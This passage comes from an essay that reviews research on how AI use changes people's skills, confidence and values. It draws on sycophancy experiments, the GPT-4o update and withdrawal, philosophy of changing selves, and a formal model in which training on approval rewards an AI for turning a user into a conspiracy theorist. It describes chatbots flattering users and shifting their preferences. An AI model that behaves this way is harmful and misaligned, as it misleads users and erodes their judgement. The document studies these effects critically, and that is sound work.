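The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying from the AI. The researchers excluded 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, so the AI group may have kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken without AI, and the gap between the groups' solve rates fell from 17 points to six. Six points is the more believable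 figure for fractions, and it is still a noticeable loss after a session of about 15 minutes.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who said they had asked for hints and 89% for those who said they had not used the AI. These groups had scored about the same on the earlier test, so differences in ability are an unlikely explanation. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been in a hurry. There was also no penalty for skipping a problem, so someone who gave up on a fraction problem might have persisted with a task she cared about.

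Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After seeing an AI finish a task in seconds, they may feel that doing it themselves is too much effort. They may also fail to learn what they can do, because they never struggle through a problem alone. If these explanations are right, a loss of capacity could also change a person's desires and self-concept, so that she wants help more and believes less in her ability to do without it. The experiments did not test either explanation directly.

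Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI could improve later unaided work. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI, then tested everyone without it. On the first test, which had five questions, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. That gain is about a third of a question. A week later the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, and it wrote better essays without help.

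The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues' participants practised a skill most of them already had, with an AI that had the answers. Contractor and Reyes's students had to learn new material in a fixed time, and they used ChatGPT most often to explain concepts. Students who mostly had the AI do the work handed in better essays on the day, but the advantage was gone when they wrote without AI a week later. Only 9% of the AI users fell into this group, so the estimate for them is rough. Still, both studies suggest that people lose more when AI replaces their thinking than when it supports it.

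Other results are less favourable than Contractor and Reyes's. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which 117 people wrote essays. ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned. In another experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI did not finish significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later quiz.

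People may overlook a loss of skill because their work with AI looks good. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) studied people solving logic puzzles. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Judging people by their performance with AI would have overestimated how well they did alone. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so the gap may partly reflect who needed it. The overestimate still matters to a teacher or employer who sees only the assisted work, and to a user deciding how far to rely on AI.

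The longest-running evidence is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for a signature of AI-assisted practice in their records. Users with a stronger signature tended to improve more slowly, except those who had appeared on the rosters of two elite programming contests. The study's explanation is that qualifying selects for people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. But slow progress may also lead people to use AI, since someone who is stuck has more reason to ask for help.

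None of these experiments tested whether people became worse at judging AI. Someone can forget how to add fractions and still recognise a manipulative product. Persistence may matter more than arithmetic for judging AI, because it takes effort to find out whether a convenient system is good for you. But Liu and colleagues measured persistence over three short problems, which is limited evidence for conclusions about citizenship.

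### Being told that you are right

Chatbots often flatter people's view of their own conduct, which is part of their self-concept. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them excessively. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The study used posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

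The researchers then ran two experiments on how sycophantic AI affects people. In the first, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of conversation. About half, chosen at random, talked to a sycophantic version, and the rest talked to one that was less ready to endorse what they had done. Afterwards, the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the second experiment, 804 people read about an invented conflict and a single reply from an AI, and imagined they were the person in the story. The effect on how right they judged themselves to be was about twice as large, perhaps because people are easier to sway about a conflict in which they have no stake.

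The study compared two versions of an AI, so it does not show how far either version moved people from where they began. The less sycophantic version may have caused part of the gap by persuading some participants that they had been wrong. The sycophantic version was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view, which may be one cause of the effect. A user might value fairness as much as before and still misjudge a quarrel because she has thought about only one side.

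The finding has held up in more data. In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report that, across three experiments with 2,405 participants, even a single interaction with a sycophantic AI reduced people's willingness to take responsibility. But in the live conversations they still measured what people intended to do, and people who say they won't apologise sometimes do so later.

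AI can also make people more confident without praising them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who has a hypothesis, h*, and receives examples that an AI chose to fit it. By Bayes' rule, each example d multiplies the odds of h* against a rival hypothesis h by p(d | h*) / p(d | h), the probability of seeing d if h* is true divided by its probability if h is true. If the AI draws its examples from those that h* predicts, this ratio is greater than 1 on average. Even a perfectly rational user will therefore grow more confident in h*, whether or not it is true, if she takes the examples for a fair sample of the world. Suppose someone has to guess the rule behind some sets of numbers. The rule is "any rising numbers", but she suspects "rising even numbers". If the AI shows her 2, 4, 6 and then 8, 10, 12, both examples seem to confirm her guess, although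 1, 2, 3, which also fits the real rule, would have refuted it.

The paper also reports an experiment in which people tried to find a hidden rule. Among participants who used a GPT model with its default behaviour, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. The effect was small (d = 0.24) and varied a great deal between people, but it occurred without any instruction to the model to flatter users. Since the model's examples can all be true, checking its facts would not reveal the problem.

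### A portrait of one's own values

AI can also give people a description of their own values. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 people chatted for a month with Day, a chatbot built by the researchers. They also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire about their values, and Day inferred answers to the same questionnaire from the conversations. In an interview, participants compared the two sets of results and read the AI's reasoning for each item.

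The two accounts matched moderately well, with a correlation of about 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 63.6% of the AI's answers fell within one point of the participant's own. Five of the 20 participants preferred the AI's account to their own. One realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another said that Korean habits of answering surveys led her to "always pick something in the middle". A third thought the AI might have picked up "what I really believe versus what I want".

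The study used people's own answers as the baseline for judging the AI, but for these five the AI's answers seemed better. The AI's answers may have captured something they had missed, or its reasoning may have convinced them of a false picture of themselves. Yun and colleagues report that some participants found the reasoning so persuasive that they immediately revised their understanding of themselves. The researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Several participants noticed the bias in themselves as it happened. To find out which revisions were improvements, researchers would need a third source of evidence, such as the participants' later choices or the opinions of people who know them well.

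With 20 people, no comparison group and no later interview, the study can't show how common such revisions are or whether they last. It also doesn't show that anyone's values changed, because someone who corrects an answer after misreading the question has changed only her description of her values. It does show how a change might begin. One participant noticed that an AI persona imitating him began sentences with his filler words, and he resolved to start his own sentences differently. If people act on an AI's account of who they are, the account could become more accurate over time even if it was wrong at first.

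### Wanting the product and changing one's mind

In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants who had talked to the sycophantic version of the AI also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. So people preferred the version that made them less willing to repair a relationship. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users gave a thumbs-up to potentially distorting conversations, which suggests a similar preference outside the laboratory.

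People liked agreement long before chatbots existed, so the participants' preference for flattery may predate their use of AI and does not show that AI changed their desires. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence of change, because wanting and liking diverged in some participants over the four weeks. The distinction matters for companies that train models on ratings. If users simply like flattery, ratings will lead a company towards a product that suits a bad taste. If the product also strengthens that taste, each round of ratings will come from people whom the previous version has influenced.

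Writing with an opinionated language model also affects users' views, according to a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues that Liu and colleagues cite. But if an AI persuades someone that a new tax will hurt the poor, she may oppose the tax without any change in her values. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to ask users about more than the topic of the conversation.

### Brief shifts and lasting changes

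People's preferences shift all the time without AI. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that hunger and arousal change how patient people are and how they judge risks. Values such as security and benevolence are much more persistent. So a difference that appears in one questionnaire, minutes after one conversation, is weak evidence that AI has changed someone's values. A difference that appears across many kinds of situations and remains months after people stop using the AI would be stronger evidence.

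No experiment described here meets that test. The outcome Cheng and colleagues measured concerned a single quarrel. Contractor and Reyes followed up after a week, but the effect that lasted was on knowledge. The study of Norwegian doctors has the longest follow-up after people stopped using AI, but it measured only how often the doctors found polyps. Kirk and colleagues saw people's wants begin to change, but someone who wants an AI companion more in the fourth week may lose interest after a few months without it.

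Temporary effects can still matter to governance, because many people never stop using AI. If performance falls while people use AI and recovers when they give it up, a regular user always performs at the lower level. Someone whose AI companion tells her every evening that she was right may never go long enough without hearing it for the effect to wear off. She would then give her shifted opinion to pollsters and vote on it.

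Brief shifts might also accumulate. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. Many people's preferences about AI companions must be weak or uncertain, since the products are so new. Someone who chooses a companion over a call to her sister on a tired evening may afterwards think a little more highly of companions and choose one again the next day. Passing wants could plausibly become lasting values this way, but no experiment has tracked people to see whether they do.

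### The attachment to GPT-4o

These effects can complicate real decisions, as they did with GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. In its account of the mistake, OpenAI said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal had weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its general release had seemed to like it, much as participants in Cheng and colleagues' study liked the sycophantic AI.

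OpenAI replaced the older version of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, but restored it within days because users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date, and users protested again.

Their attachment was a reason to keep the model. People had built working habits around it, and some had come to rely on its company, so they lost something when it was removed, whatever had caused the attachment. Another study by Yun and colleagues recorded a similar loss on a small scale. A technical reset erased Day's memory of a participant who had built up a warm rapport with it in Italian, and she felt that she had lost her "bestie", though she had known throughout that Day was a research chatbot. GPT-4o was also useful in ways unrelated to flattery. The students in Contractor and Reyes's study who learned more with AI than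 without it were using GPT-4o.

The protesters' attachment to GPT-4o was also a reason to doubt their wish to keep it. Even without the April update, GPT-4o tended to side with its users. For their experiment with invented cases, Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts in which people had judged the person describing the conflict wrong and GPT-4o had not. Their results suggest that when a model sides with people in this way, they trust it more and want to return to it, even though it makes them worse at seeing the other side of a quarrel. Some of the protesters' attachment may therefore have come from behaviour that a careful developer would want to remove.

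One of these reasons concerns what users would lose, and the other concerns how far their wish to keep the model is evidence that it was good for them, so neither cancels the other. A company could accept that the grief was real and still retire the model, perhaps with more notice and help in moving to another. It could also doubt that the wish shows the model was good for users, yet keep the model because withdrawing it would hurt them. Knowing where such wishes came from isn't enough to decide how much authority they should have.

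The protests also give little idea of how typical the protesters were. People who didn't miss GPT-4o had no reason to campaign, and nobody had asked the protesters what they wanted before they first used it. A company could learn more by withdrawing a model from a randomly chosen group of willing users and asking them several months later whether they still wanted it back. If they did, the wish would look less like a passing effect of daily use. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might have recovered from a dependence or formed an adaptive preference, in which people stop wanting what they can't have.

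## Does any stable standpoint remain from which to judge?

The protests over GPT-4o left open how much authority a wish has when the product helped to create it. On a pessimistic view, every verdict on AI has the same weakness, and nobody is in a position to say how AI should be designed. The argument runs as follows:

1. The criteria for designing AI get their authority from the values of the people it affects.
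2. Using AI changes those values and people's ability to judge.
3. People can therefore reach different verdicts on the same system before and after using it.
4. Preferring one of these verdicts takes a further value judgement, which is itself open to change.
5. So no standpoint is both authoritative and unaffected by the AI under judgement.

People who believe some things are good regardless of what anyone values will reject premise 1. For those who accept it, premise 2 depends partly on evidence. There is good evidence of short-term changes in skills, confidence and wants. Evidence of lasting changes in values is still lacking, though the history of the contraceptive pill makes them plausible. Premise 3 is only that verdicts can differ, so premise 2 has to be true only some of the time for premise 3 to hold.

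Premise 4 is more doubtful. It would be false if people could identify the better verdict without relying on values that AI might also change. They might try to do this by always trusting the person as she was before the change, as she is after it, or as she would be if she were fully informed and had reflected carefully.

### Trusting the earlier self

The product has not yet influenced the earlier self, but she may not know what she is judging. The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem prominent in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way. Her example, given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is the durian, a fruit that people either love or despise. Someone who hears that it smells like dead rats still does not know how she will like it. Other experiences change what a person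 cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reserves the term for experiences that do both, such as falling in love for the first time.

Paul's most vivid case is the choice to become a vampire. No human can know beforehand what a vampire's life is like. Becoming one might also change a person's preferences, so even if she could know, she might value that life quite differently before and after. Paul calls the problem "doubly serious" for this reason, in a passage that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes in its review of the book.

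A year with an AI companion is less drastic, and someone considering it can ask people who have already tried it. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) defends this kind of reasoning, in which a person treats her own future reaction as one more uncertain fact and estimates it from evidence about others. Paul objects that a person who decides this way defers to other people's preferences and becomes alienated from her own decision. That objection has some force for a person deciding how to live, but much less for a legislator, who has to rely on evidence about other people anyway. But the evidence describes how users felt after the product had changed them, so even if most of them end up glad, the legislator still has to decide how much weight to give their gladness.

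The earlier self may also have bad values. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, mentions Huck Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. If Huck had obeyed the convictions he started with, he would have handed Jim over. Nearly everyone now thinks Huck's sympathies were better than his principles, but that judgement also depends on the values of the people making it.

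People do not always want to keep the values they have. Giang, one of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything he does but would like to care a little more about frivolity. He has a friend who seems to get the balance right, and he expects that spending more time with her would change him. Protecting Giang's present values from her influence would go against what he wants for himself.

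### Trusting the later self

Public policy already has a test that relies on the later self. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option. They proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it steers would judge themselves better off afterwards. Sunstein and Paul later raised a difficulty for this test, which Pettigrew (2022) develops in *Nudging for changing selves*. Suppose a government nudges someone who prefers to be childless into adopting a child. He bonds with the child, comes to value being a parent above everything else, and is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, but only because it changed the values by which he judges it.

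Expecting to be glad of a choice can be a bad reason to make it, even when the expectation is correct. In a case that Pettigrew adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. A child conceived in three months would face no such risk. Deborah can foresee that if she conceives now, she will love the child and be sincerely glad she did not wait and have a different one, but that is no reason to do so.

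Later regret can also mislead. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a novel in mind that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she had not written it. Similarly, a student might come to think poorly of an AI writing tutor because it had improved her taste so much that its advice now seemed crude to her.

Pettigrew also has a counterexample to requiring approval both before and after the change. A man would be content without children but thinks he would be slightly more content with them. In fact, parenthood would make him value his life far less, but he would then value a life without the child even less. He therefore approves of the choice both before and after making it, even though he would have been better off childless. An addictive product could pass the test in the same way. Someone tries it because it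 seems mildly attractive, and a year later she enjoys very little, and enjoys days without it least of all.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test named in their title may have no unique answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with whatever they chose. They think a measure of welfare might settle these cases, but see serious difficulties in comparing very different goods. Someone would also have to decide what the measure should include.

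The later self's opinion still has some value, because she has usually learned something. People often approve of their education because it changed them, and few would say that this discredits their opinion of it. But her approval alone does not show whether the experience informed her judgement or spoiled it. Finding out requires some idea of what good judgement about the matter would be.

### Asking an ideal adviser

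Thaler and Sunstein's test, as Pettigrew interprets it, relies on the judgment of an improved version of the later self, who has all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. Philosophers often call such a figure an ideal adviser. The hope is that the companion user, who wants very different things in January and December, would give the same answer at both times if she were fully informed and rational.

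Before anyone can consult this adviser, someone has to decide which habits of thought are irrational. Pettigrew gives the example of a worker who pays £140 a month into his pension and whom the government wants to nudge up to £200. He refuses because he cares very little about his life after retirement. The ideal version of him would lack this indifference and welcome the nudge if it is a fault in his reasoning, but would share it and object if it is one of his values. Experts disagree about how far such indifference is rational. Pettigrew thinks governments should nearly always go by the person's own idea of rationality, but he points out that the choice might change this idea.

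AI companions raise a similar difficulty. If we judge a companion by what an ideal version of its user would want, we have to decide whether that version is still lonely. A lonely version would feel the need that the product serves, and one who is never lonely would have little use for it. More information would not settle which version to consult.

In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised deeper objections to ideal advisers. Sobel doubted that a single adviser could appreciate all the lives a person might lead. Some lives, such as that of someone in a closed religious community who has never thought of leaving, depend on not knowing the alternatives. An adviser who has experienced those alternatives cannot know that life as the believer does. If she forgets each life before trying the next, it is unclear how she should compare them once her memories return. Rosati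 objected that someone who had experienced so much might have become a very different person, and that the person she advises would have no obvious reason to follow her preferences.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied idealisation to the whole of humanity in coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. The AI would act on what people would want, where their wishes converged, if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. These conditions can conflict, since someone who wishes to be devout may lose her faith as she learns more. The outcome might also depend on what the imagined growing up includes, because people who grew up with AI constantly present could end up wanting different things from people who grew up without it.

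Premise 4 would be false if every reasonable way of idealising people led to the same wishes from any starting point, because nobody would have to choose between idealisations. Nobody has shown that this would happen, and nobody can carry out the idealisation to check.

### The Russian nobleman

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a woman who has to decide between her husband's earlier and later selves. As a young man in nineteenth-century Russia, he expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her to agree. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them,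 she should think that he no longer exists. In middle age he loses them and asks her to let him revoke the document.

Someone who has received a promise can normally release the other person from it, except when his judgement is impaired. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend may ignore his later pleas because they come from his addiction. Parfit supposes that the husband's judgement is unimpaired, but suggests that the wife may still feel bound, because she may see the young man she made the promise to as a different self from the man who now wants to cancel it.

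This depends on Parfit's view of personal identity. He holds that what matters in survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits, and that these can be stronger or weaker. He compares people to nations. A historian may treat England's past as the history of one nation or of several successive ones, and once she knows how much changed, there is no further fact about whether the nation survived. Similarly, when the connections within a life grow weak, it may be more accurate to speak of successive selves. Parfit says that his view makes such claims more plausible, but not that it entails them.

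Even if the wife should keep her promise, it does not follow that the young man was right about the land. Suppose the ideals came in the opposite order, and a hard-hearted young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give the estate away, then grows generous in middle age and begs her to release him. Many people who sided with the young socialist would probably side with the older man here. If so, they are judging by the ideals and not by which self came first. They can do this fairly easily because nothing in the Russian's life has affected their own values. People judging a widely used AI system may find it harder, because the system may have changed the values they judge it by.

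### Giving every self a weight

In Pettigrew's own proposal, a person is a kind of committee of her past, present and future selves, and the present self chooses on behalf of them all. The present self considers how much each self values each outcome, gives each self a weight, and picks the option with the highest weighted average.

Many philosophers think that past selves should have no say in a person's present decisions. Pettigrew disagrees, partly because people can owe their past selves something. In his example, Blandine gave up time with her friends for years because she wanted to be a musician. Then her values changed abruptly, and she now wants to study physics, at a university that would not have accepted her without those years of work. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother made sacrifices for her education and wanted her to go to university. It seems reasonable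 for Roshni to take her grandmother's wishes into account, and Pettigrew argues that Blandine may also take into account what her past self wanted.

The weights given to a person's different selves often determine the result. Aneri, for example, is choosing between joining the police and taking a conservation job. With her current values she would find police work frustrating, but training would teach her to value conformity, and she would come to like the work. On one set of numbers that Pettigrew tries, she should join the police only if her future self gets more than a quarter of the total weight.

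Giving every self equal weight favours options that change people's values to fit their circumstances, so it is not neutral. Suppose a woman can either make an oppressive society somewhat better or come to approve of it as it is. Under equal weights, she should choose to approve of it if her approval would be strong enough. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. Equal weights would also favour an AI companion company that made its users' attachment as intense as possible, because the intensity would count in the product's favour.

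He therefore suggests that people may give more weight to selves whose values are close to their present ones. This helps prevent a future self whose values a product has changed from outweighing the present one. But it also means that the companion user would favour January's values in January and December's in December, so the two selves would still disagree, now about how much weight each set of values should get.

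Pettigrew answers this objection by arguing that someone who chooses on behalf of other people should consider what they value but need not consider how they would have distributed the weights in her place. He thinks the same is true of someone choosing for her other selves. This is a fair answer for a person who has to decide and can only do so from her present point in life. It doesn't help a legislator, who is neither the January self nor the December self and still needs a set of weights.

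Pettigrew sets a stricter test for governments. A nudge must be the better option both by the weights the person would give her different selves before the change and by the weights she would give them afterwards. He admits that governments will rarely know enough to apply this test, partly because many people have never settled how much their future selves matter to them. His method also allows a person to give no weight to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. But she has to judge which values those are, and she might have judged differently a year earlier.

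### The Anchoring Problem

Designers of AI advisers face a practical choice between a user's earlier and later values. Lang discusses advisers that would help each user live by her own values instead of a creed that developers had built in. Because her values will change, the adviser could keep adjusting to her current ones, which Lang calls chasing the horizon, or hold to the ones she began with, which he calls dropping anchor. The Anchoring Problem is the difficulty of deciding between these.

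In Lang's design, the adviser keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she aspires to be, and its advice is meant to bring her closer to the second. Suppose she has said that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she asks the adviser whether to eat a meat dish her host has offered. When the adviser reminds her of her aspiration, she replies that she doesn't hold those values. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, or she may have changed her mind. She may also still believe that eating meat is wrong and be denying it because the dish is tempting. The adviser will help her make excuses if it always defers to her, but it will hold her to a value she has given up if it never does. Lang admits that a real change of mind and an excuse can look almost identical in conversation.

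People make this distinction in everyday life, and it does not always favour the older value. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Bill, a lifelong atheist, is dying and terrified, and he wants to call a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill is still an atheist at heart and fear is tempting him to act against his values. Brenda is also a lifelong atheist, but Michelangelo's Pietà moves her so deeply at the Vatican that she converts. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she too calls for a priest. Her request seems to express her own values, although they are only a few days old.

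Lang wants advisers to make such distinctions through what he calls co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user both have to give reasons. The adviser asks what has changed and points out where the user's new claims don't fit her past statements or behaviour. It demands more explanation for a sudden, large and poorly motivated change than for a small, easily understood one. If the evidence is unclear, it waits before updating its picture of her. The user has to prove only that her new values are really hers, not that they are good. This is more sensible than always deferring or never deferring, and it would probably catch many excuses.

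It still requires a standpoint. The adviser needs a theory of how values change, including some way of telling a lapse from a conversion. Lang considers letting users personalise this theory as well, but concludes that this would be self-defeating. If the adviser used its method for vetting changes to approve a user's replacement for that method, it would give up the authority on which its approval depended. So the method can't be entirely up to the user, and developers have to commit to some view of value change beforehand. This supports premise 4, even though Lang thinks the Anchoring Problem can be overcome.

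The adviser might also change the values it is supposed to track. Lang accepts that people who trust machines too readily could come to believe false things about themselves and then make them true by acting on them. He replies that advertisers, politicians, friends and families already influence people's values, and that designers could make advisers cautious by default. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz is more worried about power. He argues that personalised advisers might turn social injustices into problems of individual aspiration, and that the public should be able to contest the norms these advisers apply. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), Lang answers that his design would exclude interference by third parties if companies followed it, but concedes that it would be hard to verify whether they had.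 Without verification, users have little reason to treat a commercial adviser as a neutral judge of how they have changed.

### Unchanging, authoritative and usable standpoints

Attempts to find a rule for picking the right self have had little success, so premise 4 looks fairly strong. But people who accept the argument may think it proves more than it does, because "no stable standpoint" could mean that no standpoint is unchanging, that none is authoritative, or that none is usable.

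The argument comes closest to showing that no standpoint is unchanging. Even here, premise 2 is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether AI changes some of people's values or all of them. The evidence supports at most the claim that it changes some. It would be reasonable to conclude that nobody can guarantee in advance that AI won't change a particular value, which is a weaker conclusion than that AI will change every value.

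To show that no standpoint is authoritative, the argument needs a further premise, that a standpoint loses its authority if AI has affected it or could affect it. This is hard to believe as a general principle. Medical training changes how a student sees a patient, and people trust her judgement more as a result. A court's ruling has authority even though a higher court may overturn it. Authority depends on whether the influence made the judgement better or worse, and knowing that there was an influence doesn't settle that.

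A defender of the argument could reply that premise 1 leaves no standard for "better" and "worse" apart from people's values. But then the companion user's January values and her December values both have authority under premise 1, since the product affects her at both times. The legislator therefore has two conflicting authoritative standpoints rather than none. Legislators often have to weigh conflicting values, but here the law will also help determine which values the user ends up with.

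The argument still leaves us with usable standpoints, because many decisions don't require anyone to rank the companion user's January views above her December ones. She would probably object at both times if the company secretly sent her conversations to her employer, or if the companion encouraged her to harm herself. Agreement between the two selves doesn't prove that they are right, as the case of the unhappy parent showed, but governments often act on weaker grounds. The argument does raise a problem for deciding whether the state should restrict companions at all, because the two selves disagree about that. The problem is worst when the decision is also hard to reverse, because a legislator who sides with the wrong self can't easily make amends to the other.

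### Judging some values by others

Values usually change a few at a time, but Premise 4 treats a person's standpoint as a single thing that changes as a whole. The search for the right self tends to hide this weakness. The companion user may come to want the companion and think of it as a friend, but she probably still cares about honesty and about her sister. She can therefore ask whether the companion has deceived her and whether she has been seeing less of her sister, and use the answers to judge her new wishes. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, some participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. Their falling enjoyment likewise gave them a reason to question what they wanted.

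People also differ in what changes and how fast. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that value changes can be gradual or abrupt, and can come from outside a person or from within. The user's sister may never have tried a companion. A former user may have liked it for six months and then grown bored. In the Netherlands, people who kept to the older sexual morality could still criticise the new one. Such people can judge the product under discussion as long as it has left some of their relevant values unchanged, even if technology has influenced them in other ways.

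On this account, preferring one verdict to another requires a further value judgement, which is also open to change (premise 4). But people can rely on a value that is open to change while it remains unchanged. They may later revise it in the light of other values, so their judgement is fallible, but they can still judge.

The reply has limits, because an unchanged value may have no bearing on the question. Nor is it necessarily better than a changed one, since prejudices can be very stable. The companion user might also decide that her old idea of honesty was too strict for a friend who is a piece of software. She would then be using a changed value to revise an unchanged one, and anyone defending the reply would have to explain why that was a mistake.

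Slow change that reaches everyone is a more serious difficulty. Lang observes that values can shift so gradually that people don't notice until an event or conflict draws their attention to it. His adviser requires the most explanation for sudden changes, so it might let a long series of small ones through. Suppose a society replaces a random tenth of its values every decade. At any time, people can judge the new values by the nine-tenths that have survived the past ten years. But after a century, only about 35% of the original values remain. People may have had good reasons to accept each change even if those at the beginning would have rejected the result.

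AI could make this worse by moving many people's values in the same direction. If most people talk every day to a few similar systems, the values they would use to judge a change may shift along with the values they are judging. People who avoid AI would also be affected, because they live among people who use it, just as the contraceptive pill changed norms for people who never took it. C. S. Lewis had a related fear in the 1940s, that one generation might gain the power to shape the values of all later ones.

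This rejoinder is weaker than it first appears. Moral change has often been slow and widespread. The condemnation of slavery spread over generations until hardly anyone defended the older view, yet few people think that modern opponents of slavery lack the authority to condemn it. So the fact that a change was slow and reached everyone isn't enough to discredit the standpoint it produced. A critic of AI needs to add that AI's influence is likely to worsen people's judgement, for instance because the companies behind it profit from the approval it produces. That claim is about how the change happens, and people can investigate it.

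Written records also help. People can write down now what they would object to in an AI system, and their successors can compare those objections with what they have come to accept. The successors may still think their predecessors were wrong, but they will know there was a disagreement. When values change slowly, a bad change could go unnoticed, and the risk depends on how quickly values change and how evenly the change spreads. As long as some people adopt AI late, use different systems or give it up, others can learn from the contrast. If nearly everyone used the same few systems from childhood, they would have far less to compare themselves with.

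## Can a formal model decide which preferences an AI should serve?

Anyone who trains an AI system has to specify what the training should maximise. If the system changes its users, that specification will favour some versions of them over others, whether or not the developer meant it to. A formal model makes this choice explicit, and might help to settle it if the model yielded a rule that served people well however their preferences developed.

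### A decision problem in which the person changes

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a problem that calls for a series of decisions. It has four parts. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the states are the situations the robot can be in, such as a dirty kitchen with the battery half full. The actions are what it can do, such as cleaning or returning to its charger. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function scores every step, perhaps with a point for each room cleaned. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

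In a standard Markov decision process, the reward function stays the same throughout. That is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, because its owner will still want clean floors tomorrow and cleaning them doesn't change what she wants. It is less reasonable for an AI companion, which may change what its user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore propose the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process. It adds the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers everything in her that affects how she evaluates the AI's behaviour. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition function gives the probability of the next θ as well as the next state. The AI's actions can therefore change the person, and the same event can get different scores depending on which θ's reward function is used.

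θ includes beliefs and moods, so it also changes when a person is merely hungry or misinformed. This means the framework covers much more than value change. Carroll and colleagues define θ this broadly because existing methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate a preference from a passing mood or a mistake.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is a person named Bob. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob gives doing nothing a score of 10 and conspiracy theories −100. After seeing them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives them 100 and doing nothing −100. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his natural state. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so they call the case normatively ambiguous. If one policy were best by every set of preferences Bob could come to have, nobody would need to choose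 which set the AI should serve.

### Why training on approval can reward influence

Suppose a developer trains the AI to maximise Bob's total approval, scoring each step by how he feels at the time. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 points. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100, then 100, then 100, for a total of 100. The highest-scoring policy therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he hates the idea at the start.

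The AI can change his preferences without intending to manipulate him. Training makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned approval, and the approval score is the same whether the AI satisfied a preference or replaced it with one that was easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If a person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it, then changing the person is the highest-scoring policy over a long enough period, because any loss from making the change happens only once and the gain recurs.

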